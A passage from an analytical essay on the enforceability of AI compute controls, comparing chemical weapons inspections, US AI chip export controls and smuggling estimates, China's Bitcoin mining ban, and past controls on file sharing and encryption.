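The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer parallel to AI because thousands of ordinary companies handle relevant chemicals. By July 2023, its inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes in total. They also make about 240 visits to civilian industry in a normal year. Some 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so each would be visited about once every 20 years on average, although inspectors go to the riskier ones more often.

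Here too, the known violators were mostly governments. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the convention's investigators later blamed its air force for further attacks with sarin and chlorine. In September 2017, inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons. Less than six months later, attackers used a Russian-designed nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denies responsibility.

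Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site at short notice, and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow the same for AI. No member has ever done so, which suggests that governments may hesitate to use such a right even when they have strong suspicions. The inspectorate gained an important power in 2018, when members voted by 82 to 24 to let it name those responsible for attacks in Syria, but that power was also limited to chemical weapons.

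Germs are much easier to hide than missiles, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

### The leak in AI chip controls

American limits on selling AI chips to China are the closest current test of compute governance. The Commerce Department restricted advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, then lifted that restriction in July. Officials watch exporters, resellers and large buyers abroad, not people who only use AI. Malaysia's trade minister said in an interview, reported by Fortune (2025), that the United States had also asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that arrives there.

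Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

The researchers reached their estimate by two routes. First they added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Reducing this total for allegations that may be false and raising it for undetected smuggling gave 530,000. Then they multiplied the likely number of grey-market dealers in China by the likely sales of each and added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, which gave 700,000. Both figures are uncertain. The researchers think investigators may have detected as little as 10 per cent of the diverted chips or as much as 80 per cent,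 a range based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the two estimates are not fully independent. Customs records provide more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

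The smuggled total is more than three times the "missing 1 per cent" of the world's chips considered earlier. It appears to be widely scattered, however. One dealer told the *New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. If those were H100s, at 40 per cent utilisation a single order of 300 could do this much in 100 days:

300 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 10^24 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether at that size. A leak made up of such orders would be tolerable in an agreement to slow the largest companies, but not in a strict ban.

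Some Chinese developers can use Nvidia chips without smuggling them, because American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips abroad. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, intending to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Fortune (2025). A treaty would have to cover how developers use chips as well as where the chips go.

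In one respect, the export controls are probably easier to evade than a treaty would be, because selling smuggled chips is legal inside China. If China had signed a treaty, its police could shut the dealers down. But someone evading a ban on AGI might expect a much larger reward than a chip dealer does.

### Prosecutions, a scandal and the bills in Congress

The largest prosecution began in March 2026, when the Justice Department charged people linked to the server maker Supermicro with diverting Nvidia technology to China. Prosecutors allege the scheme sent $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed many of them on. On 8 December they added a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, to the case. They say he financed server purchases for Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, and helped ship the servers to China. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner,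 2026) reports that one defendant is awaiting trial and two are fugitives. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Megaspeed was already under suspicion because Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites listed about 86,000. An official chip register would work the same way, by comparing purchases with the chips on site. Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the company in the Supermicro case as separate, so if the new charges show that some of the chips are the same, the total of alleged diversions will fall.

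Enforcement was slow even after the gap was discovered. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* cites unnamed officials who say that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and that Commerce paused its work later that year. They say the Justice Department, which was running a criminal investigation, had asked for the pause. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", whereas Kornbluh accuses it of failing to act on the case for a year. Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received little.

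In early December, lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether he had knowingly helped the diversion and about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive who US officials allege is a Chinese spy. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law. Officials are accused here of being too lenient with a very valuable company. Controls can fail this way as well as through the overuse of power that critics of AI control fear.

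The affair has helped to revive stricter legislation. On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three export-control bills, which Congress was on track to pass within days. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. In 2025, Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from the previous defence bill.

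Another of the three, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where exported chips are, which could be site inspections, statements from companies or a signal that a chip sends when it comes online. The version that a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this version mentions only "periodic" audits, which would give smugglers time to move chips in or out before inspectors arrived.

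The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that it could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this.

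The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a whistleblower bill, passed the Senate unanimously in May and went to the House (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). It is not one of the three bills reported to be in the defence package. The House version would pay informants, including foreigners, 10 to 30 per cent of any fine above $1 million that resulted from their information (PolicyRisk, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*).

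Chip controls have already expanded from particular companies to whole classes of chips, and may soon include tracking. In 2027, Foster plans to introduce a bill requiring a licence to operate advanced AI chips, which would let officials decide who may use them as well as who may buy them. Controls can also be loosened, as the H20 rules were, but that happened for commercial and diplomatic reasons, without any finding that the powers were excessive.

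### Bitcoin mining in China

Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that compete to solve numerical puzzles to earn bitcoin. The work spreads easily among many owners because the machines exchange very little data. China's government began cracking down on mining in May 2021 and had declared a nationwide ban by September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated China's share of the world's mining from the internet addresses of miners who used several large services.

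| Date | China's share of Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 76% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| June 2021 | 34% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

The figure of zero is almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge researchers thought many miners had hidden their location at first and then become less careful after a couple of months. Even so, the speed of the whole network roughly halved between May and early July as Chinese machines went offline.

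The authorities began with the easiest targets. In June, Sichuan province told electricity companies to cut off 26 suspected mining projects within days. Inner Mongolia had already opened a telephone line for the public to report miners, and officials elsewhere searched for them through internet addresses. This was partly level 5 monitoring, by a state that already had extensive powers over the internet and faced no independent court. The campaign removed the large sites in weeks, but about a fifth of the world's mining remained in the country, if the Cambridge figures are right.

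Some officials who should have enforced the policy had an interest in mining. In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former Communist Party official in Jiangxi, to life in prison for corruption and abuse of power, which included helping a mining company.

Mining also came back. In November 2025, Reuters reported an industry estimate that China had about 14 per cent of the world total. Its share had been 46 per cent before the ban, but the network had grown at least fivefold since the spring of 2021, so the smaller share represented more computation. Newer machines do more work per unit of electricity, which makes a given amount of mining easier to conceal. Better training methods would similarly make AI training easier to conceal.

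China's ban on cryptocurrency mining shows that even an authoritarian state may shrink a decentralised network without eliminating it, but a ban on AI training could be easier or harder to enforce. Miners could sell their coins abroad and ship their machines to Kazakhstan or the United States, and the network as a whole had recovered by the end of 2021. A worldwide ban on AI training would leave fewer places to move to and might remove the income. On the other hand, miners can keep earning after half of the others have stopped, and a ban on AI training would fail if even one forbidden model were completed. Because China already monitored internet use heavily, its mining ban also cannot show whether enforcement would lead a country without such powers to create them.

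### File sharing and encryption

Napster let people copy music from one another's computers, but it kept the index of who had which song on its own servers. Record companies sued the firm, and it shut the service down in July 2001. That month the programmer Bram Cohen released BitTorrent, which lets users pass pieces of a file among themselves. Early versions needed servers called trackers to connect users, but from 2005 users could find one another without them. Courts have since closed many BitTorrent websites and convicted the founders of the best-known one, The Pirate Bay, but the software still works.

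Because some file-sharing networks had no central company to sue, the American record industry pursued individuals. Between 2003 and 2008, it took legal action against about 35,000 people, including a 12-year-old girl whose family settled for $2,000. Investigators joined the networks, recorded users' internet addresses and asked internet providers for their names. In December 2003, a court limited this practice by ruling that the industry had to file a lawsuit before it could demand a name. France went further in 2009, passing a law that allowed repeat offenders' internet connections to be cut off, but dropped that penalty in 2013. File sharing continued throughout, and cheap legal streaming probably did more to reduce it than the lawsuits.

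Encryption software spread even more easily. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies generally could not export products with keys longer than 40 bits without a special licence. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found a key by trying possible values on about 120 computers for eight days. The limit had stayed fixed while computing got cheaper, and the same would happen with a compute threshold that nobody lowered.

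Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a strong encryption program that reached the internet in 1991 and quickly spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case. To show how absurd the export rules were, MIT Press published PGP's code as a book, which anyone could legally export and scan. The government relaxed most of these rules in January 2000.

Officials tried to extend control of encryption from exports to domestic use, though they did not search homes for copies of PGP. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while government agencies held spare keys. The scheme was voluntary, and it failed after public opposition and the discovery of a technical flaw. The weak encryption required for exports remained a security risk after the export rules ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still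 trick many websites and browsers into using it.

### Whether scarcity kept the controls narrow

| Controlled item | Whom the authorities mainly watched | How much leaked | How far powers spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Governments and nuclear facilities | One treaty member left and built a bomb; others ran secret programmes | To some nuclear research |
| Missiles under New START | Military bases | Little known before inspections stopped | None |
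| Chemical weapons | Governments and chemical plants | Attacks by states | To naming attackers |
| AI chips | Exporters and large buyers | About 3 per cent of the world's AI compute | To more chips; location checks proposed |
| Bitcoin mining in China | Mining sites, then electricity and internet users | About a fifth of world mining | Unclear, since the state already had broad powers |
| Shared music | One company, then thousands of users | Most of it | To lawsuits against individuals |
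| Encryption software | Exporters and authors | Nearly all | Domestic scheme proposed, then dropped |

The cases broadly support the idea that controls stay narrow while the controlled item is scarce and bulky. Inspectors of missiles and plutonium had no reason to approach the public, but people tracking down songs and Bitcoin did. In a milder example, American shoppers have had to show identification and sign a log since 2006 to buy cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine, because some people use the drug to make methamphetamine.

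When narrow controls failed, however, democracies often gave up instead of building a police state. The United States abandoned most of its encryption limits, the record companies stopped suing their customers, and France stopped threatening to disconnect people from the internet. These cases are evidence that failed controls do not automatically lead to tyranny. They are less reassuring for anyone who wants to prevent AGI, because giving up on controlling Napster's successors only reduced record sales. Governments might have accepted much harsher methods if they had believed that a copied file could kill millions of people.

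*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, accepts the pattern for nuclear weapons but denies that AI belongs on the same side of it. It argues that a warhead programme needs rare materials and visible sites, while AI depends on data, methods, chips and people spread across the world economy. Its main example is Huawei, which was selling a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip within a year of the United States tightening its controls. That shows the controls did not stop Chinese chipmaking, but one phone chip is weak evidence about the supply of AI hardware, in which Huawei remains far behind Nvidia. The argument is much stronger for methods and finished models, which are more like PGP encryption software than nuclear material.

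Some earlier controls may have avoided surveillance of the public because few people wanted the technology, rather than because it was scarce. Hardly anyone outside a government wants a ballistic missile, so a missile treaty would not require monitoring the public even if missiles were cheap. AI chips are the only item in the table that is both hard to make and in huge commercial demand, and their controls have leaked heavily within a few years. That is only one case, but it is the closest to the proposals for AI.

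The cases are also not a random sample. They are well-known attempts to control particular technologies, and a list of government responses to frightening events would show more harm to liberty. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, the US government secretly collected records of most Americans' telephone calls until Congress ended the programme in 2015. None of the cases concerns a general-purpose technology worth as much as AI. Encryption comes nearest, and its value to online business was one of the main reasons the controls on it ended.

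Successful controls are harder to detect than failed ones, because a country that never starts a bomb programme leaves nothing for historians to find. The best-hidden violations also go unrecorded, so the known violations are a minimum. The cases therefore cannot show how likely AI controls would be to hold or to become oppressive.
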